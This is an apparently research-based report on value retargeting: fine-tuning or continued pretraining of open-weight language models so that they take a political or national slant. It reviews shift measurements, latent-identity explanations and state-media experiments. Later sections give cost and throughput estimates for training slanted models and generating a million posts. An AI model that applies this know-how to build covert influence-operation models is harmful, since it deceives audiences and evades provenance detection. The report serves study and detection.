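# Fine-tuning open-weight models to carry a political or national worldview: cost, use in influence operations, and detection

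## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and influence operations

A large language model writes text by predicting it piece by piece. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. The developer of an open-weight model, such as Qwen, Gemma or Llama, has published its weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. A hosted model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, stays on its provider's servers. Users send it text and get text back, and the provider can see misuse and stop it.

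Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further. Value retargeting means altering a model so that it answers from a chosen ideology or national viewpoint by default. The released model is the base model, and the altered version is its derivative. The worry is that a government, a political party or a hired firm could use a derivative in an influence operation, a coordinated attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it.

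*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) set out this worry early and in full. The report came from a collaboration between OpenAI, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which brought together 30 experts in October 2021. It left open whether propagandists would do better with models adapted to their purpose than with generic ones. It described fine-tuning a capable public model as feasible for any state, and for firms and wealthy individuals, but perhaps not for most other people. That last reservation no longer holds, mainly because fine-tuning now requires training only a small part of a model.

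### What the developer loses

A provider that catches a propagandist using its hosted model can slow or close the account or publish what it found, but the developer of an open-weight model can do none of this. Release is irreversible, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses, and anyone may study, modify and share the weights on their own computers. Taking the files off Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, does not remove the copies people already have. NTIA, the US telecommunications and information agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server.

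The developer also loses track of how others have changed the model. Open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution, sometimes across several jurisdictions, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). For example, one person might tune a model for chat, another might compress it, and a third might fine-tune it to express a political worldview, all without having to tell the original developer.

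An operator gives up little quality by choosing an open-weight model. The best open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, according to a UK government estimate reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). That estimate covers hacking skills, not writing, but models could already write passable political posts in 2022, so a lag of months hardly matters for influence operations. Openness also lets outside researchers examine models and businesses adapt them, which is why policymakers do not simply want to eliminate it.

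### Five ways to give a model a slant

Training is only one way to make a model argue for a side. The methods store the slant in different places, which determines whether a copy of the model keeps it.

| Method | What the operator does | Do the weights change? | Does the slant persist without instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Tells the model which side or persona to take | No | No |
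| Retrieval | Supplies slanted documents along with the question | No | Only while those documents keep coming |
| Activation steering | Alters the model's internal signals as it runs | No | Only while the steering code is running |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the finished model on a small set of examples | Yes | Yes |
| Continued pretraining | Trains it further on plain documents | Yes | Yes |

Prompting costs almost nothing and can be enough to make a model argue a political position. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda Factories*, gave small local models personas such as "far-left" or "condescending" and found that they held their ideological positions, more forcefully in a back-and-forth than in a single reply. The persona mattered more than the choice of model, and he ran the tests on a powerful laptop. These results should make fine-tuning in particular somewhat less alarming, because an operator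 who only wants partisan comments may not need to train anything.

One advantage of fine-tuning over prompting is that it can shift a model's answers further. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, compared the two methods on the same material. They measured the result with a lean score, which places an answer between two ideological endpoints; here a second model assigned the scores, from 0 to 100. The shift on a question is the tuned model's average score minus the original model's. Five training examples in the prompt moved OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the same direction as fine-tuning, but only a fraction as far. The training sets held only 50 to 200 examples, and a model fine-tuned only on slanted economics answers also shifted on criminal justice and the environment. Such a change of views on topics absent from the training data is called ideological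 generalisation.

Fine-tuning also makes the slant persist. A person who downloads the fine-tuned model and asks a neutral question gets a slanted answer, with no hidden instruction to find and delete. Visitors to a website cannot tell whether the slant comes from fine-tuning or from a concealed prompt that the operator adds to every conversation.

Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search the web or a document store before answering and add what they find to the model's input, so a skewed collection skews the answers. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while it processes a question. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used it to shift political answers in several languages.

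Continued pretraining uses plain text, such as an archive of state-coordinated media (news that a government scripts or curates), so nobody has to write the question-and-answer pairs used in ordinary fine-tuning. The model picks up the text's outlook along with its vocabulary and supposed facts, though this usually takes far more text than fine-tuning does.

### How LoRA works

Most of a model's weights sit in large grids of numbers, called matrices, which multiply the signals passing through. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in every matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original matrix W as it is and trains a small correction to it:

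W' = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The person training the model chooses a small value for r, the rank. The product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added together, but BA requires training only r × (d + k) numbers, whereas W contains d × k.

Take a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 at rank 16. B holds 65,536 numbers and A holds as many again, which makes 131,072 trained numbers against about 16.8 million fixed ones, or one for every 128. B starts out as all zeros. The correction is therefore zero at first, and training sets off from exactly the base model's behaviour. (In practice a constant also scales BA, which makes no difference to the count.)

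Hu and colleagues hypothesised that the change a model needs for a new task has a low "intrinsic rank", meaning that it runs along a few directions, however large the matrix. This would explain why such a small correction is enough. The idea is plausible for politics. A model trained on much of the internet has already been trained on a lot of nationalist and socialist writing, so tuning probably works less by teaching it those arguments than by making one of those voices the default.

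For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. People can share this small file, known as an adapter, and quickly swap it for another, so they can use a single base model for several worldviews. They can also add BA to W permanently, which produces a derivative model of the same size and speed as the base.

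Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of examples, but learns less efficiently when the data exceed what the adapter can hold, as very large collections of plain text do. A few hundred political questions and answers are far below that limit, but continued pretraining on decades of a national news agency's output might reach it.

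### Refusals, seeded websites and open advocacy

Value retargeting is often confused with three other things. The first is removing a model's refusals, which changes whether the model will answer, while retargeting changes which side it takes. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable safeguards, but this is not a count of propaganda models. People can also give a model a slant without altering its safeguards. Every dataset that Graham and colleagues used passed OpenAI's screening of fine-tuning data.

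Seeding the web is a different operation, in which the propagandist publishes articles and waits for other people's chatbots to find and repeat them. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested the hosted Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream outlets had hardly covered. Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims, and 70% of Claude's and 71% of Mistral's repeated claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that the British think tank Demos found a much lower rate in 3,000 answers by five models. About one in six supported or amplified the claims of a sanctioned Russian organisation, another 31% used its narratives without mentioning where they came from, and 52% rebutted them. The gap is probably due in large part to the Index's choice of questions,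 since a chatbot that finds only one account of an event has little to compare it with.

These are serious findings, but nobody in them retrained a model. The weakness lies in the search results, and GDI accordingly suggests a list of sites for chatbots to exclude. Such a list would do nothing about a privately retargeted model. (Seeded text may also slip into a developer's next round of training data, and then the weights do change, but it is the developer who unknowingly does the training.)

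Of the three, open advocacy is the hardest to distinguish from an influence operation, because both can use the same technique. Goldstein and colleagues define influence operations as covert or deceptive efforts to sway a target audience, whether or not the message is true and whoever sends it. By that definition, a party that trains a chatbot to argue for its programme and publishes it under its own name is campaigning, but if it uses the same model to write as two hundred invented pensioners, it is conducting an influence operation, even if everything the model writes is accurate.

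People also adapt models to a country or culture for legitimate reasons, and the political result may surprise them. *Friend or Foe* (2026) compares four variants of one base model, Gemma 3 12B, on questions around Russia's war in Ukraine. Cultural fine-tuning produced systematic drift, but the make-up of the training text, the coverage of each language and the format of the questions explained more of a variant's leanings than its nominal cultural origin did. Companies can also shift a model's politics by accident. Graham and colleagues got ideological shifts by fine-tuning on workplace HR guidance and practical finance questions. A measured slant is therefore poor evidence of intent and no evidence of concealment, and an assessor has to look at how somebody used the model to establish either.

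### From a model to an audience

An operation needs a model, text from that model, accounts or sites to distribute the text, and an audience that reads it and is influenced by it. Goldstein and colleagues instead treat building a model and getting access to it as separate steps, followed by dissemination and belief. With open weights, an operator can complete the first two steps by downloading a model. Fine-tuning improves the model and perhaps the text, but it doesn't help the operator get people to read it.

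Influence operations have failed at these later stages before. The Inside Syria Media Center, a front for Russian military intelligence, published articles under the names of invented journalists and was exposed when articles under one name began to copy those under another. A language model would have prevented the plagiarism, but it would not have brought the site readers.

People who discuss "AI propaganda" usually combine five claims: that a model can be fine-tuned to carry a political or national worldview, that doing so is cheap, that someone has done it in a real operation, that it influences people, and that outsiders can detect it. Each claim needs separate evidence, but people regularly present proof of one as proof of another.

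In 2022, a researcher fine-tuned a public model on posts from the forum 4chan, named it GPT-4chan and put more than 30,000 of its posts on the forum. This shows that a fine-tuned public model can be used to post on a forum at scale, and it suggests that one person can do it. It is weak evidence about real influence operations, since 4chan lets people post anonymously without an account, so distributing the posts took very little money or effort. The number of posts also doesn't show whether any reader changed their mind.

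On cost, Goldstein and colleagues offer a simple test. Suppose a person can write L_h posts in an hour or review L_r machine-written ones, and that a share p of the machine's posts is usable. When running the model costs almost nothing, the machine is cheaper as long as

L_r / L_h > 1 / p

If one post in five is usable, the model saves time as long as the reviewer can check more than five posts in the time it takes to write one, which is not hard. Fine-tuning can help because a model that stays in character produces a larger share of usable posts (p), so the reviewer wastes less time. But if a good prompt already makes p high, tuning saves little. The formula does not include the price of accounts, sites and staff.

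Whether anyone has fine-tuned an open-weight model for an influence operation has to be judged from particular cases, such as CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news sites. The record is skewed toward hosted models because their providers can monitor users. OpenAI, for example, has blocked accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar. Nobody can monitor a model on a private machine in this way, and Olejnik concludes that threat reports will miss much of the serious activity. He may well be right, but if local use leaves so little trace, a shortage of known cases doesn't show whether it is rare or common.

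The effects of influence operations are even harder to establish. Researchers mostly count clicks and shares, which are poor measures of influence, and intelligence agencies have a history of exaggerating their own successes. Goldstein and colleagues cite a study of American Twitter users in late 2017 that found no substantial effect on political attitudes from interacting with accounts of the Internet Research Agency, Russia's best-known troll operation.

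Detection can mean recognising that a machine wrote a text, recognising that a set of accounts is coordinated, or establishing provenance, which requires evidence of which model produced a text or which base model a derivative came from. An investigator may succeed at one of these without succeeding at the others. Olejnik points out that an operator can swap models in an afternoon, while servers, posting schedules and network proxies tend to stay in place, so a platform may well take down a whole network without learning which model generated its posts.

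## How much training data it takes to shift a model's political views

Training on 50 to 200 examples can shift a model's political views, as in the experiments by Graham and colleagues, and so can training on a few thousand news articles scripted by a government. The size of these shifts is harder to measure because the result depends on how researchers ask the questions and who scores the answers.

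### Why questionnaires mislead

Researchers often give models political questionnaires designed for people. The best known, the Political Compass Test, has 62 propositions with four answers each, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and places the respondent on an economic axis and a social one. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) objected in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* that a model may answer differently when it must pick an option than when it can reply freely, and that rewording a proposition can also change its answer. Forced answers are therefore a weak guide to what people will read when they chat with a model or see its posts.

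The order of the answer options affects how far a model's views appear to have shifted. Graham and colleagues compiled 159 questions, each with one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer, and had GPT-4.1 reply with a single letter. The untuned model picked the left-leaning answer 61% of the time when it came second and 78% when it came first. A derivative tuned on 200 right-leaning economics answers was far more sensitive to order. It picked the left-leaning answer 23% of the time when it came second but 62% when it came first, so a test using only the latter order would hardly suggest a right-wing model.

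The first version of this test always listed the right-leaning answer first. That order inflated the derivative's measured rightward shift from 27 percentage points to 38. It also made a control model trained on balanced economics answers look almost unchanged, when it had moved 10 points to the right. Graham and colleagues found the problem themselves and corrected it by averaging over both orders.

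The Compass gives odd results on the same models. GPT-4.1 starts at −8.4 on its economic axis, where negative numbers are left-wing. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics answers moves the score to −4.0, but fine-tuning on balanced answers moves it slightly further right, to −3.5. Rewriting the right-leaning answers in a chattier tone, with the same arguments, moves the score to +1.4, yet the model trained on them shifts less in free text than the one trained on the original wording.

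Questionnaires are still useful for confirming a large effect, since people wrote them and no second model has to judge the answers. The Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice tool from Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, compares a user's positions on 38 policy statements with those of the parties. Untuned GPT-4.1's answers matched the Greens most closely. After the model was fine-tuned on 100 answers expressing a taste for things like country music, its closest match was the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag, at 89% agreement. A shift that large is unlikely to come from question wording or option order.

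### The shift measure and its controls

The alternative is to ask open questions, let the model write what it likes, and have a judge score the text. For a question p, the shift that Graham and colleagues measured is then

Δ(p) = s̄(p, tuned model) − s̄(p, base model)

where s̄ is the mean lean score over several answers, because a model words its reply differently each time. Their judge gives 0 to a strongly right-wing answer and 100 to a strongly left-wing one, and they divide by 100. A negative shift is therefore a move to the right.

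In an invented example, a base model answers a question about prison sentences five times and scores 0.60, 0.64, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.66, an average of 0.62. The tuned model scores 0.40, 0.36, 0.44, 0.38 and 0.42, an average of 0.40, so the shift is −0.22. If two more questions on criminal justice shift by −0.12 and +0.04, the average shift for the category is −0.10.

Three questions are too few to give a reliable result. Graham and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples of the questions and recalculated the average to see how much a result depended on the choice of questions. They counted a category as shifted only if the resulting 95% interval excluded zero. They resampled questions rather than individual answers because five replies to the same question are not independent.

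A model's final position depends on its starting score as well as the size of the shift. GPT-4.1 averages about 0.58 before tuning, slightly left of centre, so a shift of −0.05 brings it closer to the centre and a shift of −0.20 moves it to the right of centre. A claim that somebody has made a model "more right-wing" should include the starting and final scores.

Any fine-tuning changes a model somewhat, so the experiment also needs a control, a copy trained on balanced answers to the same questions. On GPT-4.1, the average shift over ten political categories was −0.20 with the right-leaning economics set, +0.20 with the left-leaning set and −0.05 with the balanced set. Measured against the control, the right-leaning answers account for a shift of −0.15 and the left-leaning answers for +0.25.

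The judge's scores also need checking, particularly because GPT-4.1 was scoring models derived from itself. Graham and colleagues had three other models rescore the same answers. All three sets of scores agreed closely on which categories had moved and in which direction, but they differed on the size of the shifts. The two shifts were −0.14 and +0.24 when scored by GPT-4o, and −0.21 and +0.15 when scored by Claude Sonnet 5. The direction of the shifts is well supported, but these figures can't show whether it is easier to push a model left or right.

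For the remaining control, a few-shot baseline, Graham and colleagues put five training examples in the untuned model's prompt and told it to apply the same perspective to every topic. If prompting alone produces the same shift, the training has added little.

### How few examples are enough

The figure of 100 examples goes back to Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* They had GPT-4 write about 6,000 questions on six topics, such as immigration, race and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then tuned Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, and the hosted GPT-3.5 on up to 1,000 answers from one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 labelled each of the tuned models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and the average was the model's score.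 (The signs are the reverse of those in the shift measure above.)

Both models shifted on topics they had not been trained on. To find out how little data this took, Chen and colleagues tuned Llama on smaller sets of answers about gender and sexuality. With 100 left-leaning answers, its scores on the economy and race came close to −1, and its score on immigration went from roughly neutral to about −0.7. With 100 right-leaning answers, it moved well to the right on the economy and race but hardly at all on immigration, where a gradual shift took several hundred more answers.

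Two features of the scoring probably make the effect look stronger than it was. A score of −1 means that every answer leaned left, however slightly, so the score can't fall further if the answers become more extreme. This may be why Chen and colleagues found that 500 left-leaning examples had little more effect than 100. Their template for generating answers also includes an instruction to respond with a distinct political ideology. If they used it in testing, as seems likely, the scores measure which side a model takes when told to take one.

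Chen and colleagues also found that slanted examples could shift Llama when they made up only about 2% of the training data, with 1,000 slanted answers mixed into some 52,000 ordinary ones. This result is separate from the one for 100 examples.

Dilution mattered much more in the newer experiments. When Graham and colleagues mixed 200 slanted economics answers with 200 answers to everyday and coding requests, the left-leaning model lost about half its shift but stayed significantly shifted in all ten categories, while the right-leaning model stayed significantly shifted in only two. These results are hard to compare with those of Chen's team, which used five times as many slanted answers, openly political questions, and a smaller, older model. The disagreement matters little for deliberate retargeting, since an operator has no reason to dilute the data. It matters more if slanted text slips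 into someone else's training set.

The later datasets were small and mostly bland. They covered economics in dry academic prose (200 answers), musical taste (100 or 150), practical business and finance (62) and workplace HR (50). Claude models wrote the answers, and the researchers checked that each set stayed on its subject and that its claims were factually defensible, except in one deliberately false set on food safety. The 62 business answers produced a shift of −0.13 in their right-leaning version and +0.15 in their left-leaning version. The HR set shifted GPT-4.1 left about 90% as far as the left-leaning economics set did.

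To test whether the effect depended on machine-written text, Graham and colleagues also used questions and answers published by think tanks. Training on the 147 from the Tax Foundation, the Heritage Foundation and the Cato Institute produced an average shift of −0.07, and training on the 92 from the Economic Policy Institute and the Center for American Progress produced +0.11. These results show that human writing can produce the effect, but they are weaker evidence that it spreads between topics, because the material was openly political and covered several subjects.

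The number of examples is a crude measure of training data because examples vary in length. The music set had 100 answers on country music and hip-hop, mostly a sentence or two long, while the economics set had 200 paragraphs on subjects such as tax policy. Tuning on the music answers took about 19,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per model, including repeats, compared with an average of about 183,000 for the main economics models. Yet the right-leaning music set shifted GPT-4.1 slightly further than the right-leaning economics set did, so short, blunt statements of taste apparently carry at least as strong a political signal as longer passages on policy.

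### How far the views spread

After training on right-leaning economics alone, GPT-4.1 shifted by −0.32 on criminal justice, −0.25 on the environment, −0.20 on history before 1900 and −0.13 on cultural taste. The version trained on left-leaning economics shifted by +0.15 to +0.23 in all ten political categories. Both versions also shifted on everyday matters such as food and consumer choices. On 46 questions with no obvious political side, such as those about jigsaw puzzles, they shifted by only −0.02 and +0.05, so the training had not pushed every score in one direction.

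The few-shot baseline had less consistent effects than training. Five right-leaning examples in the prompt shifted the model by −0.21 on economics itself, compared with −0.26 from training. On other subjects they shifted it by an average of only about −0.01, compared with −0.21 from training, and on criminal justice they moved it slightly left. Five left-leaning examples, however, produced an average shift of about +0.15 on other subjects, compared with +0.20 from training.

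An operator can get about three quarters of the effect from GPT-4.1 without any training if they want left-leaning answers, but needs to tune it to get right-leaning answers across the board. This is probably because GPT-4.1 already leans left, which would also explain why dilution weakened the right-leaning model more. The asymmetry might reverse for a model that started on the right, but that is a guess, because every model that either team scored before tuning leaned left on average.

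### Does it work on open-weight models?

GPT-4.1 is a hosted model, so its provider can refuse a training job. Graham and colleagues therefore repeated the main experiments on the open-weight Gemma 3 12B, using LoRA and the same training files. The table compares the economics results. Negative numbers are shifts to the right, and the forced-choice columns give the change in the share of left-leaning answers.

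| Economics training set | GPT-4.1, free answers | GPT-4.1, forced choice | Gemma 3, free answers | Gemma 3, forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.20 | −0.27 | −0.04 | −0.18 |
| Balanced | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| Left-leaning | +0.20 | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

In free answers, Gemma's shifts were less than half the size of GPT-4.1's. Training on the balanced control set moved Gemma at least as far to the right as training on the right-leaning set did. Gemma started at 0.58, so the balanced answers may have drawn it towards the middle, to 0.52. But the model trained on the right-leaning set ended at 0.54, which is still left of centre. On this measure, there is no good evidence that the right-leaning data made Gemma right-wing.

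The forced-choice test separates the right-leaning set from the control. However, Graham and colleagues report results for both orders of the options only for GPT-4.1, where a fixed order had inflated the rightward shifts. Gemma's −0.18 may be too large for the same reason. A larger adapter or longer training increased the shift in both directions, so the small effects on free answers probably partly reflect light training.

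The leftward result on Gemma is sound, and the experiments on Llama-2-7B show that fine-tuning can move an open-weight model in either direction. It is still uncertain how far 200 restrained answers on one subject would move a recent open-weight model to the right. An operator could simply use more examples or more openly political ones.

### State news as training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang et al., *Nature*, 2026) reports six studies of how state-coordinated media affects a model's answers. Most concern commercial chatbots, but in the third the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese.

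They trained three copies on three collections of Chinese documents:

- newspaper articles that the government had scripted;
- other articles from the state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length;
- a random sample of Chinese web pages, without those that shared much wording with state-coordinated media.

Waight and colleagues saved a version of each copy of Llama after every 6,400 documents. Training on plain text does not turn a model into a chatbot, so they gave all the versions and the original Llama the same brief training on English instructions. They then asked each version 144 questions about China in Chinese, and GPT-4o judged whether its answer or the original model's was more favourable to China's government. If the documents had made no difference, the new answer would have won about half the time. After 6,400 scripted articles, it won almost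 80% of the time.

The 80% win rate measures how often an answer became more favourable, not how often it was propaganda, and slightly warmer wording counts as much as a complete reversal. Some answers did reverse. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles it answered that China was a democratic country. The change was smaller on whether local elections are fair, because the original model had already answered that they were "to a certain extent".

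All three collections made the answers more favourable, which suggests that part of the 80% comes from training on Chinese text of any kind. The scripted articles had the strongest effect, and their lead over unscripted news on similar topics is the best evidence that the scripting itself matters. However, the articles were matched on broad topics, such as local politics or business and finance, so the scripted ones may also have covered more flattering events. On the autocracy question, the copy trained on web pages still answered yes, while the one trained on unscripted news answered no but described the system as a hybrid.

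The slant was strongest in Chinese and weaker in English. It also carried over to Japanese and, less strongly, to Korean, which both share some written characters with Chinese. The effects were much smaller on questions about other countries. This is no obstacle for a government addressing its own citizens, but an operator who trains a model on a Chinese news archive to post in English should expect a weaker slant.

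Waight and colleagues warn that their model was trained on the state articles last, and that late training text tends to affect a model more than early text. This limits what the experiment can show about commercial models, where state media is mixed in with the other training data. The order does match the case covered here, because someone who retargets a finished model also adds the slanted text last. The main result held when they repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. It became weaker when they translated the instruction-training data into Chinese, so later training can undo some of the slant.

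The experiment used at most 512 tokens per example, so 6,400 examples total at most 3.3 million tokens, compared with roughly 46,000 in a typical set of 200 economics answers. That difference would matter little to a government. Waight and colleagues had more than 530,000 scripted articles, and 6,400 is just over 1% of that number.

### What the model may be learning

Fine-tuning a model on answers about tax can also change its answers about prisons, and nobody has fully explained why. Graham and colleagues suggest that the model infers what kind of person would have written the training answers, a "latent identity", and then writes as that person on other subjects. A model's original training data come from people whose opinions tend to cluster. Someone who argues for low taxes is more likely than average to favour long prison sentences, so tuning a model on the first opinion may also shift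 it toward the second.

The music results fit this idea. Training on answers about country music shifted the model on criminal justice by −0.30, although the answers mentioned no parties, politicians or policies. Graham and colleagues also removed the labels from the music answers and the forced-choice options and had six models from six companies sort them into left and right. Their sorting matched the intended labels 92% of the time. The link between musical taste and politics is evidently common in the text models learn from, whether or not it is accurate about people.

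Other results also support the idea, because a simple shift to the left or right would not produce them. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on answers in the voice of a snobbish classical music lover made it more right-wing about personal relationships but more left-wing about the environment, a combination one might expect from some professors. The right-leaning economics model accepted race science when a question presented it academically, but it resisted conspiracy theories.

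Other findings suggest that some of the shift on political questions could come from word associations rather than a political identity. Graham and colleagues asked their models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork. The untuned model chose right, clockwise, starboard or east 47% of the time, compared with about 54% for the models trained on right-leaning economics and about 41% for the left-leaning ones. A political identity wouldn't explain a preference for starboard, so the training had apparently strengthened associations with the word "right" itself.

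Researchers have also looked for the cause inside models. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified "general political neurons", single units in the network that, according to Graham and colleagues, link a model's positions on different topics. Gurgurov and colleagues' activation steering acted on a model's attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another). Both results suggest that models already contain a general representation of political leaning that someone can manipulate.

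This doesn't establish that fine-tuning acts on the same parts. To test that, researchers would have to find the signal for the inferred identity, block it during or after tuning, and see whether the shift on unrelated topics disappears. Graham and colleagues propose a similar test and say the cause remains unknown. The Chinese news experiment may well involve something different, since its effects were mostly limited to China. The model could have learned stock phrases and claims about one country without adopting a wider outlook.

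### Unwanted extremes

Whatever the mechanism, an operator has limited control over the result. Graham and colleagues tested the derivatives with 85 prompts meant to draw out extreme right-wing views and 85 meant to draw out extreme left-wing views. A judge scored the answers from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1.

| Model | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
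| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning music | 0.65 | 0.30 |

The most extreme answers went well beyond the training data. The right-leaning economics model attributed racial gaps to group differences, and the left-leaning one argued that real redistribution usually requires at least a credible threat of violence. Many of the prompts were leading, so these scores overstate what an ordinary user would see. Still, a party that wanted a persuasive advocate for lower taxes would not want a model that produces race science in response to leading prompts.

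Some of this is probably a general loss of restraint rather than ideology. The right-leaning economics model also became more extreme on left-wing prompts, and training on balanced economics answers raised both scores. The balanced and right-leaning models tied on the right-wing prompts. In a rerun with five answers to each prompt, the right-leaning model scored 0.40, the balanced model 0.29 and the untuned model 0.14, so the slant does have some effect of its own.

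Ordinary ability tests would not reveal any of this. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, untuned GPT-4.1 scored 94.6%, and all but one of the derivatives scored within a percentage point of that. The exception, which was trained on false claims about food safety, scored 78.4%. A single dataset can't establish whether outright falsehoods damage a model more than selective truths do, though it would be interesting if they did, because much propaganda relies on falsehoods.

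How a shift spreads between topics is just as hard to control. When trainers tried to move Llama-2-7B to the right, its views shifted on the economy and race but not on immigration, which a nationalist operator would probably care about most. Mixing in neutral data weakens both the unwanted shifts and the intended ones. An operator could feasibly add examples on every topic that matters and check the results, but this takes more work than one would expect from the figure of 100 examples.

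The models in these experiments are also dated. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were several generations old by 2026, and GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 came out in 2025. Chen and colleagues found that larger models shifted more easily than smaller ones, which would make newer models more vulnerable. However, Graham and colleagues did not tune any reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and this step might keep training on tax from affecting answers about prisons.

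## What it costs to tune and run a slanted model

In late 2026, training a mid-sized model on a few thousand slanted answers costs a few dollars, and generating a million short posts with it costs less than $100. Staff, accounts and distribution cost far more, so cheap tuning doesn't make an influence operation cheap. A well-written prompt often costs even less than tuning.

### Estimating the training bill

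A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic in a training run at

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model uses two to process the token, multiplying the parameter by a signal and adding the result to a running total. The training program uses the other four or so to work backwards through the model and calculate how the parameter should change. Tokens are counted again on every pass over the data, so using the same examples three times triples the number of tokens.

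Dividing the number of operations by the processor's speed gives the time, and multiplying the time by the hourly rent gives the cost. These estimates assume 10^14 useful operations per second, about a tenth of the top speed Nvidia quotes for its H100, a widely used AI processor. The lower figure allows for inefficient code and idle time.

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and 4 million tokens of training data, which could be 4,000 answers of about 330 tokens, each used three times. The run needs 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (4 × 10^6) = 1.92 × 10^17 operations, or 1,920 seconds, which is 32 minutes. A 13-billion-parameter model trained on 6.4 million tokens, such as 6,400 news articles of 1,000 tokens, needs about 5 × 10^17 operations and 83 minutes. (Waight and colleagues used shorter extracts, so their run on 6,400 scripted articles would take about half as long.)

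An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that rate, the two runs cost $1.57 and $4.09. The table also includes a smaller run, a larger run, and a much higher rental rate for comparison.

| Training run | Tokens | Time on one processor | Cost at $2.95 an hour | Cost at $12.29 an hour |
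|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-billion-parameter model, 200 economics answers | 183,000 | 2 minutes | $0.11 | $0.45 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, 4,000 answers | 4 million | 32 minutes | $1.57 | $6.55 |
| 13-billion-parameter model, 6,400 long articles | 6.4 million | 83 minutes | $4.09 | $17.04 |
| 13-billion-parameter model, 530,000 articles of 512 tokens | 271 million | 59 hours | $173 | $723 |

The first row corresponds to the economics datasets that Graham and colleagues used, and the last to all the scripted articles that Waight and colleagues had. Training on even a government's whole archive costs less than $200 at the lower rental rate.

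The higher rent is Microsoft's July price in a comparison by Spheron, a company that rents out processors. The cheapest H100 in the same comparison cost $1.99 an hour. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October completed rentals were at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53. These differences matter to a company training a large model from scratch, but they matter little to someone whose whole run costs a few dollars.

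The formula overstates the computation for LoRA, which can skip calculating changes to the original weights and so reduce the 6 to about 4. LoRA also makes it easier to use a single processor. A 13-billion-parameter model takes up about 26 of an H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, but full fine-tuning normally stores several more numbers for every weight and so needs more than one processor.

Running the finished model is also cheap. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) puts a short social media post at about 40 tokens, so a million posts come to 40 million tokens. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) measured Kolibri, a text-writing model, at about 1,885 tokens per second. At that speed, a million posts take 5.9 hours and cost between $8 on an A100, an older Nvidia processor, and $21 on an H200, a newer one. On an H100 at $2.73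 an hour, they cost $16.

The model also has to process its instructions and any post it is replying to. This takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 300 tokens of input for each of a million posts would add about $40 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Software that stores the processed instructions and reuses them can avoid much of this cost.

### What people have paid

Published costs are in line with these estimates. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) tuned four models to write like ordinary Twitter users, using 800 or 2,000 real tweets and five passes over each set. They did not try to give the models a political slant, but a slant would not change the processor cost, which depends on the number of tokens.

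| Base model | 800 tweets | 2,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | $0.03, 10 minutes | $0.07, 25 minutes |
| Llama 3 8B | $0.12, 42 minutes | $0.30, 108 minutes |
| GPT-4o mini (hosted) | $0.74, 49 minutes | $3.13, 38 minutes |
| GPT-4o (hosted) | $6.13, 184 minutes | $26.11, 79 minutes |

These figures offer a check on the formula. OpenAI charged $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4o at the time, so a bill of $26.11 implies about 1.04 million tokens. By the formula, training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on that many tokens should take about eight minutes on an H100 and cost 41 cents. Dawkins and colleagues paid 30 cents. Their run took much longer because they used an older processor, but the processor cost only about 15 cents an hour.

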